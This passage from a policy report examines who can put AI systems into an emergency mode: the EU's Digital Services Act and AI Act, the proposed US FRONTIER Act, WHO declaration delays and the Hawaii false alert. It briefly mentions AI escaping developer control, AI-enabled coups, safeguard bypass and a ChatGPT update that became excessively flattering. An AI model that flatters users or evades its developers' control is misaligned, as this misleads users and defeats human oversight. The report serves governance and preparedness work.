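The trigger is a crisis, which Article 36 defines as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The law's introduction gives wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. The mode can begin only if the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, recommends a decision and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then chooses to adopt one.

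The Commission can require a platform to do three things:

- assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to
- choose and apply effective and proportionate measures to limit that contribution
- report back on both by a set date or at regular intervals

Suitable measures include changing the recommendation algorithm, adapting advertising systems and giving prominence to reliable information. But the platform chooses which measures to take, so the Commission could not order Facebook to give more weight to its quality scores. If the measures do not work, the Commission can require the platform to review them, after consulting the Board.

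The required actions can last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states. Civil-liberties groups had objected to an early version that would have let the Commission act alone and with no clear time limit. The final text fixes both problems but makes the process somewhat slower.

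That delay may be acceptable on social media, where a wave of false claims can last for weeks, but it would make the mechanism useless for a one-night blackout. The platform also needs time to assess its own role and choose measures, unless it has prepared them beforehand, as Facebook did. The Digital Services Act separately provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms and officials can draw up and test in advance.

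There is no publicly known decision under Article 36. The Commission would have to publish one, so its absence is better evidence of non-use than the lack of recorded geofencing messages in California. The first obvious occasion to use the article came in October 2023, when false and violent posts spread after Hamas attacked Israel. The Act already applied to the largest platforms, but the Commission needed a recommendation from the Board, which did not yet exist because member states had until February 2024 to appoint the regulators who would form it.

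The Commission instead sent formal requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok, and urged member states to appoint their regulators early. These requests could lead to an investigation and eventually a fine, but they did not oblige the platforms to change their algorithms while the posts were spreading.

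## Who could declare an AI emergency today?

No one can legally put AI systems in general into an emergency mode today. Developers can restrict their own models within hours, and the European Commission and some sector regulators can force a company to change or withdraw a particular product. The US president and the Chinese government have much broader emergency powers, but these are better suited to shutting systems down than to making them more careful while they keep running.

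### The difference between saying and declaring

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The bill that would do so had not advanced since it reached a Senate committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

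The speech did not require AI companies to change anything, but it may still matter politically. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes it as part of a playbook for an issue that no presidential candidate in 2028 will be able to avoid.

A speech by the president declaring an AI emergency would not by itself change any rules. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 contains no emergency measures of its own. A declaration under the Act makes powers in other laws available, and the president has to specify which of them the government will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that.

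The Covid-19 emergency shows how a legal declaration takes effect. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and the president declared a national emergency on 13 March. Together, they let the health department waive some of the conditions for payments to hospitals from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Hospitals could then treat patients in buildings that would not normally have qualified. This worked quickly because Congress had written the waiver power years earlier. No similar law changes the rules for AI when an emergency is declared.

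### What US officials can do now

The president's existing emergency powers are poorly suited to AI. The best known, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions, but only to deal with an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. It also exempts information and informational materials. Courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the government from banning TikTok, and a developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. Whether that power covers the internet is open to dispute, and closing a network would cut off people as well as AI.

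Other powers need no declared emergency. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order relies on cooperation, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that it repeatedly emphasizes a voluntary framework. The order gave several agencies until 1 August to set up classified tests of AI systems' hacking abilities and decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The government could learn from these tests that a model is dangerous, but they don't give it a new way to stop one.

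The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that a particular product now needs an export licence, as it did with Nvidia's most advanced chips in 2022. Mills (2026) reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that Anthropic received such a letter about two of its models in June 2026, but the report comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. An export licence controls who can obtain a model abroad, so American hospitals and companies could keep using it.

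Sector regulators have stronger powers over narrower groups of products. The Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device if there is a reasonable probability that it will cause serious harm or death. The SEC can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days. California's DMV used a similar power when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

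### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Section 8 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal power designed specifically for suspending an advanced AI model. As described earlier, the Secretary of Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" covers a risk that is present or impending. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be that the model contributes to harm above the bill's casualty or property-damage thresholds in one of three ways:

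- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Falls in share prices do not count as property damage, so a second flash crash caused by AI trading agents might wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in share value without meeting the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

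The Secretary must set out the facts and reasons in writing and consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, and the assessment must use those methods. A Secretary who wanted fewer constraints would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

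An order could stop a model only for certain users or purposes, or only until a particular safeguard is in place. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Someone independently running a downloaded copy would apparently be free to continue.

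The Secretary could act before making the full finding by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would require the full finding, and the Secretary could issue one only while a provisional order was in effect.

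| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends any order to congressional committees | 3 days after issuing it |
| Developer requests a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the developer receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
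| Final order lapses | 90 days after the Secretary issues it, unless renewed |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

If the developer and the Secretary both use all the time they have, the hearing decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the model would no longer be under an order, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

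At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore wait up to 45 days before an independent judge examined the evidence. A federal court in Washington could set aside an arbitrary or unlawful final order, but a suit would not automatically suspend the order.

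The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its stated conditions or the activity no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a better exit condition than Facebook's unpublished one for its election measures, because the developer would know from the first day what it had to do. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

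Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block an attempt to do so another way. The president could still restrict a model for a substantially different reason, such as a foreign threat, though the government and the developer would probably argue in court over the real reason. A president responding to an attack might also claim constitutional powers that Congress cannot remove.

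### The bill's warning channel and office

Critics have focused on how the Secretary would learn of a danger. The licensed outside verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, but only "very large" developers would have to hire one. Those are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, probably about five in all. Smaller developers would report serious incidents to the Under Secretary, who would not have to pass the reports on. The Secretary would not have to act on any warning.

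Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date but identifies two gaps in its coverage. A company that spends far more than $10 billion before it earns much revenue would not need a verifier. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, section 8 would not cover them.

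The second criticism concerns the office. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill authorises no money for the office's work. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing centre. The bill would instead create a new office and give it 180 days to write several sets of regulations.

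These criticisms are fair, though the first is slightly overstated. The Under Secretary and the Secretary work in the same department, so an alarming report would probably reach the Secretary even without a legal duty to forward it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time. The lack of staff is more serious. The Secretary has 45 days to decide whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe, and without people who can test the model, the department would have to rely on the developer or its verifier.

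Seventy-two hours is slow compared with a trading halt or a relay, but may be fast enough for some AI-caused emergencies. Self-detection would catch almost none of these emergencies, so p in the earlier break-even formula is close to zero, and a declaration reduces exposure whenever the danger lasts longer than the delay. That is more likely with a stolen model, which could remain dangerous for months, than with a cyberattack, which might be over in an afternoon.

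The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no further action in September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). No later progress is publicly known as of early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

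### The European Commission and the Chinese government

The European Commission already has a comparable power. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

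The procedure suits a problem that develops over months. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it may hold a structured dialogue with the company first. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. Such an alert could start the process sooner. But Article 93 does not provide for provisional orders in urgent cases or set an expiry date for measures taken under it.

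China's leadership issued a new national emergency plan in February 2025 that covers AI security along with more familiar dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan is part of a system that ranks emergencies at four levels of severity, with a higher level of government taking over when a lower one cannot cope. It gives officials a basis for treating an AI incident as a national emergency, but it does not define such an emergency or set different rules for AI models during one.

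Chinese officials may not need those details to act. Regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that seriously breaks the rules, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on network communications in a region. Bloomberg reported that during the national college entrance exam in June 2025, chatbots from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped answering questions about photographs of test papers. It is not clear whether officials ordered this. It was much easier than responding to a surprise, because the exam date was fixed months ahead and only one function had to stop. But it is one of the few cases of rival companies restricting their AI models at the same time because of outside conditions rather than a fault in the models.

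### Incident reports and international warnings

Most incident regimes collect information and leave the decision to declare an emergency to someone else. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most advanced models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their reporting deadlines vary widely.

| Regime | First report due | Recipient |
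|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State office for AI oversight |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Under Secretary for AI Security |

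Under the EU code, the two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the Commission, which can act on them under Article 93. California's emergency office receives reports but cannot suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would connect reporting to that power at the federal level, but the Office of Rep. Trahan says the bill aims to override closely related state laws, including all three of these. If Congress passed the bill and then failed to staff the new office, the US could have weaker reporting than it has now.

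None of these deadlines is short enough for a report to serve as a warning during a crisis that lasts an afternoon. Reports are more useful for spotting a pattern, as regulators did after the second 737 MAX crash. For that purpose, some critics of the bill want an AI counterpart to the NTSB, which can compel evidence after an air crash. The US created a similar board for hacking in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it had no power to compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation, which was easy because no statute protected it.

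An investigator of this kind works too slowly to declare an emergency. But it could give whoever declares emergencies better triggers, since each investigation might reveal what people could have measured beforehand.

No international body can order a company to restrict an AI model. Proposals for international escalation mostly follow one of two precedents. The first is a treaty, agreed after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, that requires countries to notify one another of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border. The second goes further, because it lets the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The recommendations issued with the declaration are not binding and lapse after three months.

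The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, called in Venice in 2024 for agreements closer to the first model. The group wanted national AI safety authorities to share incident reports, agree on tripwires and prepare contingency plans. A notification duty is the more realistic first step, since it would not require governments to give up any control over their own companies. But a government might be able to hide an escaped AI model more easily than a nuclear accident. Other countries can detect radiation, as Sweden did after Chernobyl in 1986, but they might find no trace of an escaped model.

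### A developer acting alone

Developers can act faster than any government. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it did not have to prove to anyone that harm was imminent before responding. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and needed about a day to finish.

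A developer can also pause before anything goes wrong. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

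No official could have ordered that delay under section 8, which would require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A company can act on a much weaker suspicion and knows more about its own models than anyone else, but its decision binds only that company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other work continues. A pause also does not change the Anthropic models that hospitals and companies already use, because it affects a model that does not exist yet.

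Developers have less control over models they have released for download, because anyone can keep running a copy. Developers may also know little about local conditions where their models are used. OpenAI could see that ChatGPT was too flattering, but if a model that summarises medical notes started failing in one region during an epidemic, its developer might not learn why.

### Powers over models and powers over crises

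The main legal powers over AI, section 8 and Article 93, apply only to a particular developer's model that is itself the danger. An order under section 8 must name the developer and the model, and the risk has to come from a weapon, a crime-like act or a loss of control. A sepsis model that raises too many alerts in a pandemic would meet none of these conditions and would fall far below the computing threshold.

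Research on emergencies also focuses on dangers that come from the model itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) assessed how well the US government could handle three such scenarios: a system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

California's geofencing messages and Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act are exceptions that deal with outside crises, though each covers only one kind of system. Market-wide trading halts also bind AI trading programs, along with everyone else. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend a system if they have reason to think it has become dangerous. Each organisation will have to notice the danger for itself, so this is closer to self-detection than to a declaration.

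General emergency laws have the opposite limitation: they cover crises but contain no instructions for AI. By the time the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the WHO, the US health secretary and the president had all declared emergencies. None of those declarations required hospitals to check their prediction models. Officials had recognised the crisis well before the alerts went wrong, so giving another body the power to declare an emergency would have added little. The hospital needed a rule connecting the existing declarations to its models.

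### Who could fill the gap

The best candidates are the bodies that already declare emergencies in each sector. They have the relevant information and can reach the organisations involved. A false alarm in one sector also would not disrupt the others, so a mistaken health emergency need not stop taxis.

| Sector | Likely declarer in the US | Existing channel | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Health secretary or state health department | Health alerts to clinicians | Recheck models that score patients |
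| Lending | Federal bank regulators | Joint guidance to banks | Review models that rely on past repayment |
| Electricity | Reliability coordinator | Energy Emergency Alerts | Restrict AI that controls demand or equipment |
| Driverless cars | State regulator or emergency officials | Geofencing messages and company hotlines | Prepare for blackouts and disasters as well as closures |
| Trading | Exchanges and the SEC | Automatic halt messages | Little, because halts already bind AI programs |
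| General-purpose chatbots and agents | None | Public emergency alerts | Nearly everything |

The hospital rule would need to require repeated checks. If the health secretary's declaration on 31 January 2020 had required a single check within two weeks, most hospitals would have had no Covid-19 patients yet and their models would have passed. Weekly checks throughout the emergency would have worked better. With the 12% threshold from the earlier example, they would have flagged the sepsis model about two weeks after the hospitals' first case. The health department would be better suited to declare this kind of emergency than the Food and Drug Administration, which had never needed to review that model.

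In lending, officials may know about a change that no detector could find. In 2020, Congress required lenders that let struggling customers delay payments to keep reporting many of those accounts as up to date. Credit records then made borrowers look financially healthier than they were. Because a law had caused the change, bank regulators knew about it and could have told every bank to treat the affected data with caution.

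General-purpose models are the hardest case, because the same model may summarise medical notes for a hospital and assess loan applications for a bank. The hospital and the bank know which of their uses an emergency affects, but the developer often does not. Their regulators could therefore require each of them to respond, with the developer supplying any tools they need. But small organisations might struggle to run the checks, and individual users of a chatbot have no sector regulator.

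For those users, the nearest thing to a channel is the public alert system run by FEMA, the US disaster agency. It already distributes warnings in a standard machine-readable format, with separate fields for event type, area, severity and expiry time. Developers could feed these alerts to their models without a new law. But the alerts are instructions for people, such as to evacuate or stay indoors, so somebody would still have to decide what each one means for an AI system. CAISI has the technical staff to help write that guidance but, as King notes, no legal authority to make companies follow it. Congress would have to give another body that authority or rely on developers to follow the guidance voluntarily.

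## What makes officials declare too late, too often or for too long?

Officials tend to declare an emergency late when they expect more blame for a needless declaration than for a delay. Emergencies last too long when the person who gains power from one also decides whether to renew it. A false alarm can start with one worker mishearing a drill. Anyone who could put AI systems into an emergency mode would face the same problems.

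### Late declarations at the World Health Organization

The WHO can declare an international emergency when an extraordinary event threatens to spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. The time its director-general and expert committee take to do so has varied widely.

| Outbreak | First official public report | Declaration | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 21 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 4 days |
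| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |

In 2009 the director-general convened the committee and declared the emergency on the same day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. The WHO was far slower to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, and at least 961 people had died by the day it did. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency two months before they did. They had worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

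The criteria may also have encouraged delay. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argues that a country's need for outside help should be a primary condition for a declaration. The rules mention that need but give more weight to factors such as case numbers, so an outbreak in a country with few doctors can become an epidemic before it qualifies.

During the later Ebola outbreak in Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times, once after the disease had reached Uganda. Its acting chair said there was little to gain and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might respond by restricting travel and trade. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and did not explain which ones an outbreak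 had met.

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), a member's account, describes how the 15-member committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and again on 30 January. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency at the first meeting, partly because the rules had no intermediate level between an emergency and no emergency. Confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 to 7,818 in the following week, though some of the increase came from more testing. An earlier declaration might have changed little, because many governments did not take strong measures until March.

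Fear of blame can cause a long delay even if officials read the evidence correctly. Suppose a declaration prevents an amount of harm B if the crisis is real and causes harm C if it is not. Declaring does more good than harm once the probability of a real crisis exceeds

C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, that threshold is 10%. But an official who expects equal blame for either mistake will wait until the probability reaches 50%. If the odds start at 1 to 19 (a probability of 5%) and double every week, the probability passes 10% after about one week and 50% after slightly more than four, so the official declares about three weeks late. Penalties can also encourage earlier declarations, as in the North American grid standard, which penalises only a failure to declare.

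Since 19 September 2025, the WHO has had a level above a full emergency, the "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists conditions that include a threat of spread across borders and strain on health systems. The United States rejected the amendments that created the level, according to South Centre (2025). It could help governments distinguish the worst outbreaks from the rest. But it is unlikely to bring earlier warnings, because the intermediate level that the committee asked for in January 2020 was below a full emergency.

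### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency agency had started a drill during the change from the night shift to the day shift. A miscommunication left the day supervisor in the wrong place to oversee it, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The recording that opened the drill included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real.

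The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency told the governor within two minutes that its alert was a mistake, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20 (MPR News, 2018), and the governor shared it at 8:24. He said he was delayed because he didn't know his Twitter password. Staff had no cancellation message ready and asked federal officials whether they could send one. The Federal Communications Commission concluded in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the slow correction.

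Afterwards, the agency required two people to confirm any alert and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send immediately. A second person would probably have stopped the alert in 2018, because other officers on duty told investigators they knew it was a drill. Requiring two people would help less if both misheard the same recording. Getting a second confirmation also delays the alert, which matters when a missile is minutes away but hardly matters in an epidemic.

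A false emergency message sent to driverless taxis would be harder to undo than one sent to people, because hundreds of cars might already have parked in awkward places. The company would need to send a cancellation through the same channel as the declaration and have a plan for moving the cars again.

### Emergencies that do not end

The US National Emergencies Act was meant to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated ones still in effect, including a banking emergency from 1933 (Little, History.com). The Act ended all four and required later emergencies to be renewed each year to stay in effect.

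The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, so roughly half of all emergencies declared under the Act are still in force. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The president renewed it for a 48th year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026).

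Most of these emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and many of the underlying disputes continue, so their age alone does not prove abuse. But annual renewal can become a formality. Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous president had renewed it early and the next notice came late.

Both houses of Congress could originally vote to end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now effectively needs two-thirds of each house to overcome a veto (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list, the one for Covid-19 in April 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

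The emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada shows how weak Congress's check on emergencies has become. The Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency in April 2025, and the House voted to end it in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (2026). Neither majority was large enough to override a veto. The House had also delayed votes on tariff emergencies. The National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* quotes a rule that each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day" under the National Emergencies Act, which kept the deadline for a vote from arriving.

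The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs instead, holding on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The ruling concerned which powers an emergency unlocks. Diamond notes that courts are often unwilling to decide whether an emergency exists at all. A precise list of what the declarer of an AI emergency mode may change would therefore probably protect people better than a careful definition of "emergency".

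Declarations have become more frequent. Presidents averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, and Trump made that many in the first month of his second term, according to The Spokesman-Review. Diamond argues that some serve ordinary policy aims. For example, one declared an energy shortage while the administration was blocking wind power. President Biden also used the Covid-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans, which the Supreme Court rejected.

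### Control over AI and the risk of a power grab

Goitein (2025) writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent a crisis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace those people with obedient AI systems would no longer face that constraint. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning, and they think a coup of this kind could happen even in an established democracy.

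An emergency mode could make abuse easier if it let one official give new instructions to many AI systems. When Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft to land on 11 September 2001, thousands of pilots and controllers carried out the order and could have objected to a plainly improper one. An AI system built to obey any authenticated emergency message might not object. Letting officials only slow or stop systems is safer, but they could still abuse that power, for example by shutting down an opponent's campaign tools before an election. Requiring a declaration to treat all systems of the same kind alike would make that harder.

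### Giving someone else the decision

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that extending an emergency should require increasingly large majorities. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% for another two, 70% for two more, and 80% for each extension after that. The 51 to 48 Senate vote against the Canadian emergency would have ended it under this scheme, because its supporters would have needed a majority to extend it.

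Ackerman's scheme works less well in a long crisis. If the president had declared the Covid-19 emergency under its rules on 13 March 2020, each extension from about the end of September would have needed the votes of 80% of legislators. Slightly more than a fifth of them could then have ended the emergency before the deadliest winter of the pandemic. With an emergency mode for AI, legislators could reduce this danger by passing ordinary laws to make permanent any safeguards that people still need after six months.

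*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) draws on the model of the Roman republic. The Senate could call for a dictator, and a consul then appointed one for at most six months, a term the dictator could not extend. The officials who declared the emergency did not wield the extra power, so they had less reason to invent an emergency. The arrangement worked only while the institutions remained independent. Sulla became dictator without a time limit after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

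North American grid rules similarly separate requesting an alert from declaring one. A health department could declare an emergency while hospitals decide how to change their AI models. Splitting the roles would be slower than letting one body do everything, so it suits an epidemic better than a cyberattack.

Automatic expiry is simpler, but it works only if renewal is difficult for the person who holds the power. The WHO's recommendations expire after three months, yet the polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force more than ten years later because successive committees supported extending it. They may have been right, since polio was still spreading. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders has the same weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing them.

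Current proposals for the National Emergencies Act would give Congress the power to renew declarations. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) would let a declaration last 10 to 14 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it, according to EconoTimes, while the Brennan Center favours 30 days. A bill in Congress would allow 20 days on which each house is in session. Calendar days would be harder to manipulate, because a long recess would lengthen the bill's period and the House has already shown that it can redefine a day.

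### Levels that make an early warning cheaper

Graded levels help officials act sooner because they can begin with a measure that does little harm if they are wrong. In the earlier example, full emergency measures became worthwhile when the probability of a crisis reached 10%. Suppose a milder level does a tenth as much harm in a false alarm and prevents a third as much harm in a real crisis. It becomes worthwhile at about 3%, so the official could declare it immediately, when the probability is 5%.

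Alert levels can also lose their meaning. The US introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism in 2002, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, before the government scrapped the scale in 2011. No official wanted to declare the country safe and then see it attacked. A low alert level for AI systems should therefore expire automatically and change something specific, such as how often hospitals check their models.

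### What rules and discretion each lose

A rule-based trigger takes the decision away from officials who fear blame, and it can act in seconds. But it covers only the dangers its designers thought to measure. People can also game its threshold. A taxi company near a limit on stalled cars could record some of them as parked. Traders who know what price drop triggers a halt may sell before the halt, a suspected behavior known as the magnet effect.

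A discretionary trigger lets officials respond to a crisis that nobody foresaw, but they need time to gather evidence and agree. They also need public confidence, which false alarms can erode, as the Hawaii agency acknowledged on the day of its mistake. An emergency that looks like a pretext could erode it too.

The WHO's rules for reporting outbreaks combine the two approaches. *Global Public Health Security* explains that a country must immediately report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. For other events, officials judge whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of trade or travel restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must report the event within 24 hours. This low threshold is reasonable because a false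 alarm leads only to a report, which does little harm.

### Which quantities could trigger an AI emergency mode

Gomez and Machado propose a similar combination for AI in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* Under their framework, officials apply eight criteria in order. They first check that AI helped cause the incident and that the incident is within scope, which excludes military use. Three findings then trigger immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work; and loss of control by the developer. For other incidents, officials consider whether several events form a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it is irreversible or could spread across borders, and whether a near miss revealed a risk that other developers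 share.

Gomez and Machado tested the framework against real incidents and compared it with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. They found that a rule requiring confirmed harm can take effect too late, because a developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but never learn how the thief uses them. Rules about single incidents can miss harm that builds up across many small ones. Legal tests, such as whether an incident breaches fundamental rights, are hard to apply under time pressure, so Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable substitutes beforehand.

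The framework treats AI as the cause of an emergency, so it would not detect a blackout or epidemic before AI systems began to do harm. The cases in San Francisco and Michigan suggest some quantities that could give earlier warning.

| Quantity | Who could measure it | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered requests for human help, by district | Taxi company | Blackout, flood or crowd | The company controls the count |
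| Share of systems in fallback | Companies, reporting to a regulator | A shock that many detectors notice | Shared blind spots |
| Share of patients a model flags | Hospitals | Epidemic | Changes in which patients are admitted |
| Gap between predictions and outcomes | Hospitals and banks | A change in what the inputs mean | Outcomes arrive late |
| Existing alerts for power, weather or health | Anyone | A crisis officials already recognise | Inherits any delay in the alert |

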